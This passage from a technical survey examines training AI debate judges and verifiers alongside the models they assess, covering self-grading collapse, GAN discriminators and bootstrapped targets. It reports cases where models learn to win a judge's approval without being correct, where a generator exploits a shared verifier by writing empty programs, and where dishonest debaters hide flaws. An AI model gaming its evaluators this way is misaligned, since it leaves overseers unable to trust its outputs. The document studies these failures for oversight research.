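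Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that a model's own verdicts can badly mislead it. The models answered school mathematics questions, judged their own answers without a key, and then trained to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. The model's verdict decided whether an answer won or lost, but no answer faced an opponent. The models answered without written reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of accepted answers rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Training the same model to match the correct answers raised its accuracy slightly and did not inflate the judge's approval.

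Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. A Llama model's acceptance of them rose from 48% to 57%, so the solver had not simply learned the quirks of its own judge. Even when three different models had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

The damage depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 8.6 percentage points. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the one it was given, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1.2%, because a wrong answer could then pass only if the judge made the same mistake. The judge had no answer key, so this gain came from what it already knew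 and would shrink on questions it cannot solve.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, co-trained a judge with better results by avoiding its own scores as labels. They worried that a judge that labels its own training data would reinforce its biases. Their system has a challenger, which writes difficult tasks, and a solver, which answers them. Training treats the solver's answer as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains to answer well. It also treats an answer assembled from solved subtasks as better than one the solver writes in a single attempt. The judge gives each answer $y$ to a task $x$ a score $J(x,y)$, and training reduces

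$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x, y^+) - J(x, y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer treated as better, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability.

Training 4-billion-parameter players with the co-trained judge gave an average score of 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers, against 52.7 with a frozen judge. On open-ended tasks, the scores were 20.8 with the co-trained judge and 16.4 with the frozen one. The frozen-judge run kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, while the co-trained run kept improving through all ten.

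Chu and colleagues checked their labels with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed that the solver's answer was better in 87.9% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later, a drop they attribute to harder tasks. Claude preferred the answers assembled from subtasks in only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round. That share stayed above half from the fourth round on and later reached 70 to 80%.

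The labels in *J-Zero* are still self-referential, because they depend only on which model wrote an answer and how. They work to the extent that the solver is better than the challenger. The judge's preferences could also affect the labels indirectly, because the solver trains on the judge's scores. If the judge favoured long answers, the solver would write longer ones, and the labels would then mark long answers as better. The judge also started as an existing reward model, so it did not have to learn from the game what people prefer.

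### Learning from an unreliable verifier

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, asked how well debaters can learn the right answers when they see only the verdict. In each round, a proposer predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question and argues with a responder, and a verifier then gives a verdict. The verifier is fixed, but the debaters know only the set of verifiers it comes from. The verifier is also sound, meaning that the proposer can guarantee a win only by defending the true answer.

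A false answer can go unchallenged even when the verifier is sound. In one of the paper's examples, the debaters face the same question every round and the proposer has two arguments, only one of them conclusive. After the conclusive argument, the verifier returns the true answer whatever the responder says. After the other, it returns whichever answer the responder names. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them until it loses. With probability 1/4 it starts with the false answer and the inconclusive argument. If the responder then names the false answer too, the proposer wins every round with it.

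A responder that plays this way is still optimal if it aims to minimize its worst-case losses, because in the worst case every responder loses every round. Over $T$ rounds, such players make at least $T/4$ mistakes on average. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring regret instead, which includes only the losses a responder could have avoided. The responder then always opposes the proposer, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, no matter how long the game lasts.

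A proposer can thus win every round with a wrong answer, even when the verifier works as intended. If a developer trained a judge on those results, every label would mark the false answer as correct. In another of the paper's examples, opposing debaters are wrong in half the rounds even when both minimize regret, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

Wrong verdicts make learning much harder. Let $d$ be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic cooperating debaters would make with a reliable verifier. If the verifier gives $k$ wrong verdicts, Lechner and colleagues prove that in some cases every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. They also give a randomized strategy that makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from $k$ corrupted ones, the number of mistakes is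 roughly $k$ plus smaller terms, so the error rate approaches the rate of corruption over time, which may never happen in learning through debate.

The theory suggests why training a judge on its own verdicts is risky, although it does not cover a judge that is being trained. The bounds are useful when $k$ is small compared with the number of rounds. A judge that has become certain of a wrong answer repeats the error whenever the question comes up again, so $k$ keeps growing as training continues.

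### Training an estimator in prover-estimator debate

When a debate breaks a claim into smaller claims, a dishonest debater can hide the flaw in a part that is too hard to check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another kind of debate to address this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover divides a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. Under certain assumptions, for any prover strategy there is an estimator of limited size that keeps a prover with wrong answers from earning much reward.

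*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether language models would learn to play this way. The prover and estimator were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and the questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The estimator trained in every round to reduce its Brier score. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, provided its labels by checking the final claims several times and taking a majority vote. The prover trained every fifth round with reinforcement learning.

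The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. Its Brier score kept swinging from round to round and showed at most a mild early improvement over an untrained estimator, and its smoothed accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters were similarly noisy. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level of the debate, but a single debate doesn't show that training caused this.

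Under the Brier score, where lower is better, an estimator that cannot tell true subclaims from false ones would reasonably guess near 0.5. A guess of 0.5 always scores 0.25, while an estimator that is right 60% of the time and always 90% confident would average about 0.33. If the labels had been its own verdicts, the estimator could have brought the score down to zero by becoming certain of everything. The noisy score that Guan and Hou reported at least came from comparing the estimator's guesses with labels from outside the game.

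Guan and Hou's experiment therefore shows that outside labels may not be enough when the players are weak and the labels noisy, but it does not test a self-referential signal. They blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, but they also list small models, short debates and an unreliable oracle as limitations. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, which would make it hard for any estimator to learn. They suggest training the estimator on a cleaned set of subclaims until its probabilities are reliable, before training the two players together.

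## Discriminators and verifiers trained together with the model they assess

In one well-studied approach to image generation, the assessor learns at the same time as the model it assesses. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from real data rather than from the generator. Training rewards the discriminator for telling the two sources apart and the generator for fooling it, so each network pushes the other to improve.

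The discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) resembles a co-trained debate judge because its output is another model's reward and it keeps changing during training. But its training labels do not come from its own verdicts. GANs therefore show how a co-trained assessor behaves when its labels are correct, and a short calculation shows what would happen without correct labels.

### The GAN objective

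Let $D(x)$ be the probability that the discriminator gives to sample $x$ being real, and let $G(z)$ be the sample that the generator makes from random input $z$. The two networks play a game over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D\; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rises when the discriminator gives high probabilities to real samples, and the second rises when it gives low probabilities to generated ones. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to increase $V$ and the generator's to decrease it. Each training round draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, updates the discriminator, and then updates the generator.

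Early in training, the generated samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ hardly changes when the generator improves a little. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to increase $\log D(G(z))$ instead of decreasing $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, which has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient.

For any given generator, it is possible to work out the best discriminator. Let $p_g(x)$ be how often the generator produces $x$. The contribution of $x$ to the objective is

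$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_g(x) \log(1 - D(x))$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Suppose 60% of the real pictures show cats and 40% show dogs, while the generator makes 90% cats and 10% dogs, and the real and generated pictures don't otherwise differ. The best discriminator gives a cat picture a probability of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9) = 0.4 of being real and a dog picture 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. The generator gets a higher reward for dogs, so it learns to make more of them. Once it makes 60% cats and 40% dogs, both probabilities are one half and the reward no longer favors either animal.

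In general, when the generator's distribution matches the data, the best discriminator outputs one half for every sample. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the value of $V$ under the best discriminator reaches its minimum, $-\log 4$ or about −1.39, only in this case, compared with −1.26 in the example with too many cats. They also proved that training converges to this point, assuming that both networks can represent any function, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and the generator's distribution moves in small enough steps. Real training does not meet these conditions.

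### What the real samples contribute

The training program labels pictures for a discriminator without anyone having to look at them. It labels samples from the generator "generated" and samples from the collection "real", so the labels are correct by construction. The real samples also anchor training to data outside the two networks. If the collection contained more dogs, the batches and therefore the updates would change, even if both networks' outputs stayed the same.

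Without real samples, the first term of the objective disappears. Setting $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ to zero in the formula gives $D^*(x) = 0$, so the best discriminator classifies everything as generated. Every sample the generator could make then gets the same score, so the scores can't be used to improve the generator.

A developer might try to fill the gap with the discriminator's own verdicts. Suppose the discriminator currently gives sample $x$ a probability $t$ of being real, and training uses $t$ in place of the label. The objective for that sample becomes

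$$t \log D(x) + (1-t) \log(1 - D(x))$$

which is highest at $D(x) = t$, the value the discriminator already gives. Any discriminator is therefore a fixed point. One that gives cats 0.4 and dogs 0.8 would stay as it is, and so would one that gives cats 0.9 and dogs 0.1. This is an inference from the formula, since Goodfellow and colleagues always had real samples.

Such a discriminator would act like a frozen judge, and the generator would learn to make only the kind of picture the discriminator scores highest. If training rounded each verdict to "real" or "generated" before using it as a label, the discriminator's probabilities would move to 0 or 1, as they did for the judge that learned from the debates it had decided.

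### Circling with correct labels

Correct labels don't guarantee that training settles down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with a game of only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. Every real sample is the number 0 and every generated sample is the number $\theta$. The discriminator's output for a number $x$ is $\psi x$, a straight line through the origin, where a positive output counts as evidence that the sample is generated. The objective is

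$$L(\theta, \psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0)$$

where $f(t) = -\log(1 + e^{-t})$ gives the original GAN loss. The discriminator changes $\psi$ to increase $L$, and the generator changes $\theta$ to decrease it. The only equilibrium is $\theta = \psi = 0$, where the generated samples match the real ones.

Suppose $\theta$ starts at 1. The discriminator increases its slope $\psi$ to separate the generated sample from the real one, and the slope pushes $\theta$ down towards 0. The slope is steepest when $\theta$ reaches 0, so $\theta$ continues into negative numbers. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and $\theta$ overshoots 0 again from the other side.

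With infinitely small learning steps, the two parameters change at the rates

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\psi f'(\psi\theta), \qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt} = \theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

These rates keep $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ constant, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Updating both parameters at once with step size $h$ multiplies $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ by $1 + h^2 f'(\psi\theta)^2$. Near the equilibrium $f'$ is one half, so a learning rate of 0.1 increases the squared distance by 0.25% per step, and the parameters spiral outwards. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles when the two players take turns updating.

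The term for real data in this game is $f(0)$, a constant, because the discriminator's line always passes through zero at the real sample. Removing the real data would not change any update. The Dirac-GAN shows that an assessor and the model it assesses can cycle indefinitely, but it doesn't show that they need real data, because the position of the real sample is already built into the form of the discriminator.

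Penalizing the discriminator by $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ for a steep slope makes the game converge. The sum $\theta^2+\psi^2$ then shrinks at the rate $2\gamma\psi^2$, and the parameters spiral inwards. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a similar penalty, on the discriminator's slope at real samples, makes more general GANs converge when training starts near the equilibrium. In their image experiments, generators trained without the penalty soon made only a few kinds of picture, a failure known as mode collapse. With the penalty, they trained a generator of faces at a resolution of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

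The penalty works because developers know in advance that the discriminator should end up giving the same output for every realistic sample. Developers of a debate judge don't know what final state it should reach, and a penalty that made its scores more alike would also make them less informative.

### Forgetting earlier fakes

A discriminator can also lose its ability to recognize earlier fakes, since it usually trains on the generator's newest samples and nothing in that training preserves the ability. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generated points bunched together and moved around the circle indefinitely. The discriminator gave high scores to regions far from the current fakes, including places the generator had just left. By step 3,500, it classified the fakes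 from step 3,000 as real.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training Is a Continual Learning Problem*, described the same circular motion and also attributed it to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. Each version of the generator gives the discriminator a slightly different task, and the generator changes to make the discriminator fail at the current one.

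Thanh-Tung and Tran also tracked the scores for a fixed set of old fake images of handwritten digits between steps 10,000 and 200,000. The ordinary discriminator's scores for the same image wandered at random, while a discriminator with a slope penalty kept them below one half. They say discriminators forget because the updates contain no information from earlier rounds, and because what helps separate current fakes from real samples can be useless or harmful for separating earlier fakes.

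The simplest remedy is to keep old fakes in the training data. When Thanh-Tung and Tran added a single old fake to a Dirac-GAN with a more flexible discriminator, the game came close to its equilibrium and fluctuated only slightly. They consider this impractical for complex data, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Giving real samples ten times the weight of fakes also helped. On small photographs, it raised the Inception Score, a common measure of image quality and variety, from 2.05 to 3.38, and results varied much less across ten runs.

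Liang and colleagues instead penalized changes to the discriminator parameters that had mattered most for recognizing earlier fakes. The penalty fades with time because early discriminators are poor, and a permanent penalty could preserve their mistakes. This improved generated images and text with little extra computation.

### What carries over to a debate judge

The first difference between a discriminator and a debate judge is that the discriminator's correct labels are always available during training, because they record which of two sources each sample came from. A judge has to identify the right answer, and knowing which debater wrote an argument isn't enough to determine that. *J-Zero*, a system that co-trained a judge for open-ended tasks, did use the source of an answer as its label, but this worked only to the extent that one model wrote better answers than the other.

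Developers could imitate a GAN more closely by collecting arguments that experts wrote for correct answers and training the judge to tell them from the debaters' arguments. But the judge might learn only to recognize the experts' style. Even if it learned more, it would need expert arguments about questions like those it would later decide, and debate is meant for questions that are too hard for the experts.

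GANs and debate also differ in what counts as success. A GAN's generator has succeeded when the discriminator gives even odds on every sample, but a judge that gives even odds to every pair of opposing answers can't reward the right one. A GAN also sets its discriminator against the generator, whereas a debate sets the debaters against each other. If the judge trains on its own verdicts, no player gains by exposing the judge's errors.

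Circling and forgetting could affect a judge even if developers knew the right answers, because neither depends on false labels. A co-trained judge could learn to ignore a trick such as the impersonation in the Google DeepMind experiment, lose that skill after the solver stopped using the trick, and fall for it again later. None of the debate experiments tested this.

One precaution would be to keep old transcripts in the training data, but how well this works also depends on the labels. Labels that mark a picture as generated, or an answer as known to be wrong, stay correct over time. If the labels on the old transcripts were the judge's own verdicts, replaying them would preserve its old mistakes along with its old skills.

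### A model that learns to approve its own answers

Language models can play both roles in this kind of training. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Cohere, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions, such as writing exactly three bullet points without using a certain word. The study tested the model on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a simple program can check. The model scored 73.9% before this training.

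Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. During training, a verifier, not a rule-based program, answered each question about the model's response, and the reward was roughly the share of "yes" answers. The method worked well when the verifier was a separate frozen model. With OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS-20B as the verifier, the score reached 84.2% after 500 steps, and with the 120-billion-parameter version it reached 85.0%. Training on the correct verdicts of a rule-based program instead brought it to 88.9%.

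Dash and colleagues then let the model grade its own responses while it trained. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400, although the measured reward improved. They call this failure always-yes collapse, in which the verifier learns to answer "yes" to almost every question about almost every response.

They identify two causes. One is that the same model writes and grades, so the responses it finds easiest to produce are also those it is most likely to overrate. The other follows from the objective. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ and $r_\theta(y)$ the reward it gives that response. The expected reward is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y)$, and its gradient has two parts:

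$$\sum_y r_\theta(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \nabla r_\theta(y)$$

The left-hand sum makes the model write responses that already score well. The right-hand sum makes the verifier give higher scores to the responses the model already writes. With a separate frozen verifier, the right-hand sum is zero. With a shared model, the reward for a response that meets two of its four requirements can rise from 0.5 to 1 while the text stays the same. Ordinary training doesn't favor either way of raising the reward.

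The self-grading model collapses into approving everything, because it earns reward for approval and loses nothing by approving a bad response. A discriminator trained without real samples would collapse the opposite way and reject everything, since it would be trained only on samples it should reject. The checklists came from another model and never changed, but they could not prevent the collapse, because the self-grading model decided whether a response passed.

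Dash and colleagues combined several remedies. The model grades each checklist item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains as a verifier on "gold" examples, which are responses whose correct checklist answers are known, and on its own recent responses, with its votes as pseudo-labels. An item in these replayed responses counts as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes are "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% are, and training ignores items in between. A penalty also lowers the rate of "yes" votes on responses that did not pass every item.

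| Verifier | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, gold examples, 3 votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.6% |
| The model itself, gold and replayed examples, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| The same with 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the untrained model | 200 | 73.8% |
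| Frozen GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| Frozen GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Rule-based program | 200 | 87.2% |

The best self-grading run gained about three points, while grading with a frozen copy of the untrained model produced no gain. Much of the gain probably comes from the gold examples, which serve as an anchor. All four stabilized runs used them, so the results don't show how well the penalty or the replayed examples would work alone. Dash and colleagues list the need for gold examples as a limitation. The stabilized runs also lasted only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed.

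The penalty depends only on the model's own votes. It discourages approval, and a verifier could avoid it by rejecting everything. The score dropped when the penalty's weight rose from 0.1 to 0.5, which suggests that too strong a penalty also suppresses justified approvals.

In an appendix, Dash and colleagues derive the penalty from a formula that closely resembles a GAN. They ask how a verifier should change so that a generator trained on its rewards becomes more likely to write good responses. Apart from a constant, the answer is

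$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{good responses}}\big[\nabla r(y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{generator}}\big[\nabla r(y)\big]$$

The verifier's objective should have one term that raises its scores for known good responses and another that lowers its scores for the generator's responses. The two terms cancel when the generator writes only good responses. The penalty approximates the second term. The first term needs examples of good responses, just as a discriminator needs real samples, but the method instead uses items labelled as satisfied. Some of those labels come from the gold examples and others from the verifier's own votes.

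### Verifiers trained on test results

Correct labels do not prevent every failure. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. It scored each program in a pair, and the researchers rescaled each score to a value $v$ between 0 and 1. Test cases then determined whether the program was correct ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$), and the model's reward for verifying depended on how close $v$ was to $y$.

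Even so, the verifier learned to give every program a score of about 0.5. Singh and colleagues call this the safe bet collapse, because a middle score is never very wrong. Suppose the reward for one program is $1 - |v - y|$ and the verifier can't yet tell good programs from bad ones, which are equally common. Its average reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} v + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - v) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever score it gives. A score of 0.5 earns this amount every time, while a score of 1 earns either 1 or 0. The reward therefore gives the verifier no reason to leave the middle until it has some ability to tell the programs apart, and a verifier that gives every program the same score is not developing that ability.

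The researchers solved this by giving no reward unless the score was within 0.2 of the true label $y$. A score of 0.5 then always earns 0, while a score near 0 or 1 earns 0.5 on average even if the verifier does no better than chance, and more as it improves. The threshold would be of little use without the test results, because if the verifier's own rounded verdict replaced $y$, any score close enough to 0 or 1 would earn a reward.

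A different failure began in the generator, which shared its parameters with the verifier. When the verifier trained on pairs of incorrect programs, the generator could start writing empty or obviously wrong programs, because the verifier earned a high reward for easily recognizing them as wrong. Correct labels made this worse, since the verifier was right every time. Singh and colleagues stopped it by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct program.

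With both fixes, co-training worked better than the alternatives. The co-trained model's programs passed all the tests more often than those of a model trained only to write programs, by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two versions of one benchmark and by 8.7 points on another. It did better despite writing only four programs per problem during training and using its other four attempts for comparisons, while the other model wrote eight programs.

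In another comparison, the verifier trained on programs that the original model wrote before training began. These programs also had correct labels, but this verifier helped less on every benchmark when the model used it to choose among its own programs. A verifier needs examples of what the generator currently writes, and the experiments on forgetting show that a discriminator also needs to retain what it learned from the generator's earlier output.

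### A verifier trained without ground truth

The strongest evidence for training a generator and verifier together on signals they produce themselves comes from Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,000 mathematics problems without using reference answers. One model again plays both roles. As a generator, it solves each problem many times. As a verifier, it checks each candidate answer eight times, each time putting the answer back into the problem's conditions, looking for a contradiction and concluding "true" or "false".

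Pseudo-labels supervise both roles, and their source depends on how often the generator gives its most common answer.

| Share of the most common answer | Pseudo-label | Training for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | The most common answer | Its verdicts on the top three answers should match the pseudo-label |
| 40% to 60% | The most common answer | None; only the generator trains |
| Below 40% | The most common answer among those the verifier accepts in more than half of its checks | Its verdicts on the top five answers should match the pseudo-label; if it accepts none, training skips the problem |

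The verifier trains on a pseudo-label, which comes from the generator's majority vote when confidence is high and from the verifier's own verdicts when confidence is low. The reward penalizes the verifier more for accepting an answer that differs from the pseudo-label than for rejecting one that matches it, which makes the verifier stricter. The whole training signal is self-referential by the definitions used here.

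Li and colleagues measured the effect of co-training by comparing it with a version of the same method that kept the verifier frozen. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 18.2% with the updated verifier and 9.8% with the frozen one. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right was 47.0% versus 28.8%. The updated verifier also led to better results on the other four benchmarks. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the generator changed, while the updated verifier's fell.

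Across six benchmarks, the full method raised the smaller model's average score from 31.3% to 42.5% without using the correct answers. Training by majority vote alone gave 32.7%, and training on the correct answers gave 45.6%. After an extra training phase, the full method averaged 50.5% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for training on correct answers, though the extra phase makes that comparison uneven.

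Part of the gain came from rewarding the generator for solutions of unusual length when they reach the majority answer on high-confidence problems, which keeps its attempts varied. Compared with a version that had neither the verifier nor this reward, the verifier alone raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 8.5% to 13.5% but lowered it slightly on AMC, from 47.1% to 45.4%, and on GPQA, from 36.1% to 35.3%. The verifier seems to work much better with the length reward than alone.

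The results show that co-training on self-referential signals does not always fail. They are still consistent with the argument that such signals can't pick out the truth, because the method relies on what the model can do before training. Li and colleagues compared the accuracy of pseudo-labels chosen with the verifier's help with that of pseudo-labels chosen by majority vote alone. The verifier's advantage peaked at just over five percentage points on low-confidence problems, shrank to almost nothing at medium confidence and vanished at high confidence, where the majority was already reliable. Putting an answer back into an equation is often easier than finding it, so the model could check some answers that it could rarely produce. Gains were mixed for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which are less capable before training.

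Late in training, about 70% of the pseudo-labels and about 80% of the rewards were correct. Under plain majority voting, the share of correct rewards had fallen to about 40%. Nothing in the training signal would correct a wrong answer that both the majority and the verifier accepted. Training made a single pass through the problems, so the results don't show how long the gains would last. Other methods without answer keys also improved models for hundreds of steps before they collapsed.

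The method would need changes before it could train a debate judge. On a question with two possible answers, the more common one always gets at least half of the votes, so its share never falls below 40% and the verifier can never overrule it. The verifier would learn only from problems with a majority of at least 60%, which is weak evidence with only two possible answers. Many debate questions also lack a test like substitution, and a judge that can't check an answer has no such advantage over the debaters.

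## Training the judge on its own later verdicts

A judge that can't check an answer may still be better informed at the end of a debate than at the start, because it has read the arguments. Its later verdicts therefore seem like a useful training target. The judge would learn to reach a verdict early in a debate that it would otherwise reach only at the end.

A verdict can also come later in training. If developers show a judge the same debate again after a thousand more training steps, its verdict may change because its parameters have changed, although it has read nothing new. The parameters of any judge that shares them with a model in training change in this way. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), for example, an 8-billion-parameter model writes eight moral arguments in response to each prompt and judges all 28 pairs itself, so every training step changes the judge as well as the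 writer.

### Temporal-difference learning

Reinforcement learning researchers have trained models on their own later estimates since the 1980s. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains this approach and its main alternative, the Monte Carlo method. Both estimate a value function $V(s)$, the total reward a model can expect from situation $s$ onwards. In the Monte Carlo method, the model plays to the end, and training then moves each estimate towards the total reward the model actually received from then on. AlphaZero similarly trains its predictions on the final result of the game.

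Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. After each step it makes the update

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \eta\,\big[r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received on that step, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The target $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is a bootstrapped target, because it includes the model's own estimate for the next situation. These targets vary less than the totals from whole games, and the model can learn from games it has not finished.

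Murphy gives an example with three positions in a row and a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. All estimates start at zero, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. The estimate for stepping forward from the third position becomes 1 on the first pass. The estimate for the second position becomes 0.9 on the second pass, and the estimate for the first becomes 0.81 on the third. The bootstrapped targets carry the reward back one position per pass.

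When the estimates stop changing, they satisfy the Bellman equation. For a model that follows a fixed strategy, it is

$$v = r + \gamma T v$$

where $v$ lists the values of all situations, $r$ lists the expected rewards, and $T$ holds the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one.

Without rewards, the equation becomes $v = \gamma T v$. If $\gamma = 1$, each value only has to equal the average of the values that may follow it, so giving every situation the same value, such as 0.2 or 0.9, solves the equation. If $\gamma$ is less than 1, the only solution is zero, because the value furthest from zero would have to equal $\gamma$ times an average of values no further from zero. That is impossible unless all of them are zero.

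Wrong estimates can also support each other when there are rewards. *Approximating Fixpoints of Approximated Functions* (Baldan, Gurke and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations between which an agent can move back and forth for as long as it likes. Leaving both earns a reward of 2, so each situation is worth 2. Without discounting, values of 3 also satisfy the Bellman equation, because the agent can always move to the other situation, which is supposedly worth 3. If a program overestimates the reward early on and sets both values to 3, better information about the reward does not bring them down later.

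Baldan and colleagues solve this by multiplying the estimates by a factor slightly below 1 that approaches 1 over time. Under certain conditions the estimates then converge to the smallest solution, which is the correct one in their problem. For a judge with no outside reward, the smallest solution is a probability of zero for every claim.

### A debate with three turns

Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 0.6 after the first turn of a debate, 0.3 after the second and 0.8 after the third. There is no reward along the way and no discounting, so the target for each verdict is simply the next one:

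$$p_t \leftarrow p_t + 0.5\,(p_{t+1} - p_t)$$

With a learning rate of 0.5, the first verdict moves halfway towards 0.3 and becomes 0.45. The second moves halfway towards 0.8 and becomes 0.55. The third has no later verdict to move towards, so it stays at 0.8.

If the developers know whether the claim is true, they can also train the third verdict towards a label of 1 or 0. After ten rounds, the three verdicts are as follows.

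| Training | First verdict | Second verdict | Third verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Later verdicts only | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Later verdicts, and the label "true" | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Later verdicts, and the label "false" | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without a label, all three verdicts settle at 0.8 whether or not the claim is true. With a label, they all move to the correct answer, because the bootstrapped targets pass the label back through the debate as they passed back the reward in Murphy's example. Murphy also describes targets taken from several steps ahead instead of one, but in this debate they would only bring the first verdict to 0.8 sooner.

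Discounting replaces 0.8 with an equally arbitrary answer. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the third verdict, which has no later verdict to train on, is trained on its own discounted value. Its target is always 10% below its current value, so it shrinks by 5% a round and halves about every 14 rounds. The other two verdicts also shrink to zero. The judge ends up certain that the claim is false, and if it trained on the opposite claim in the same way, it would become certain that this is false too.

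The calculation assumes that training can change each verdict separately. A real judge is one network, so training its early verdicts also shifts its final ones, and the common value may drift away from 0.8. Murphy notes that temporal-difference updates are not gradient descent on any objective and can diverge in neural networks. The drift could go in either direction, but without a label it would not depend on whether the claim is true.

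### Predicting a later version of the judge

Now suppose that the judge has to predict the verdict it will give on the same debate after 100 more training steps. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a judge with parameters $\theta$ gives to a claim after reading transcript $x$, the loss is

$$\big(p_{\theta_t}(x) - p_{\theta_{t+100}}(x)\big)^2$$

A judge that never changes has a loss of zero on every transcript. If it gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 now, it will give it 0.9 in 100 steps, as predicted. Every possible judge is therefore a fixed point of this signal, including one that is always wrong. A judge trained to match its past verdicts, as in ConsistRM, can also satisfy its signal by staying the same.

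The later judge may be better if it has also learned from outside information in the meantime. Suppose that correct labels lower its probability for the false claim from 0.9 to 0.2 during those 100 steps. Its earlier prediction then has a loss of 0.49, and training on that error makes the judge more accurate about the claim. But the improvement comes from the labels, which the developers could have used directly.

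### What a judge gains from hearing more

The best argument for training a judge on its later verdicts is that a verdict given after more of the same debate may be better informed. In tests by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate made people and GPT-5.2 more accurate but Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate.

Training GPT-5.2 to match its verdicts from before the debates to its verdicts from after them could raise its accuracy without a debate. The same training would probably lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. In both cases the loss would shrink as the early verdicts came to match the later ones, so a developer without an answer key could not tell which judge was improving.

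Reading more argument doesn't always help people either. When Carro and colleagues had a single advocate argue for one statement and answer the judge's questions, human accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Discussion among judges could also spread mistakes. In panels whose members were all alike, judges who began in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the correct one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels with varied members, the pattern reversed.

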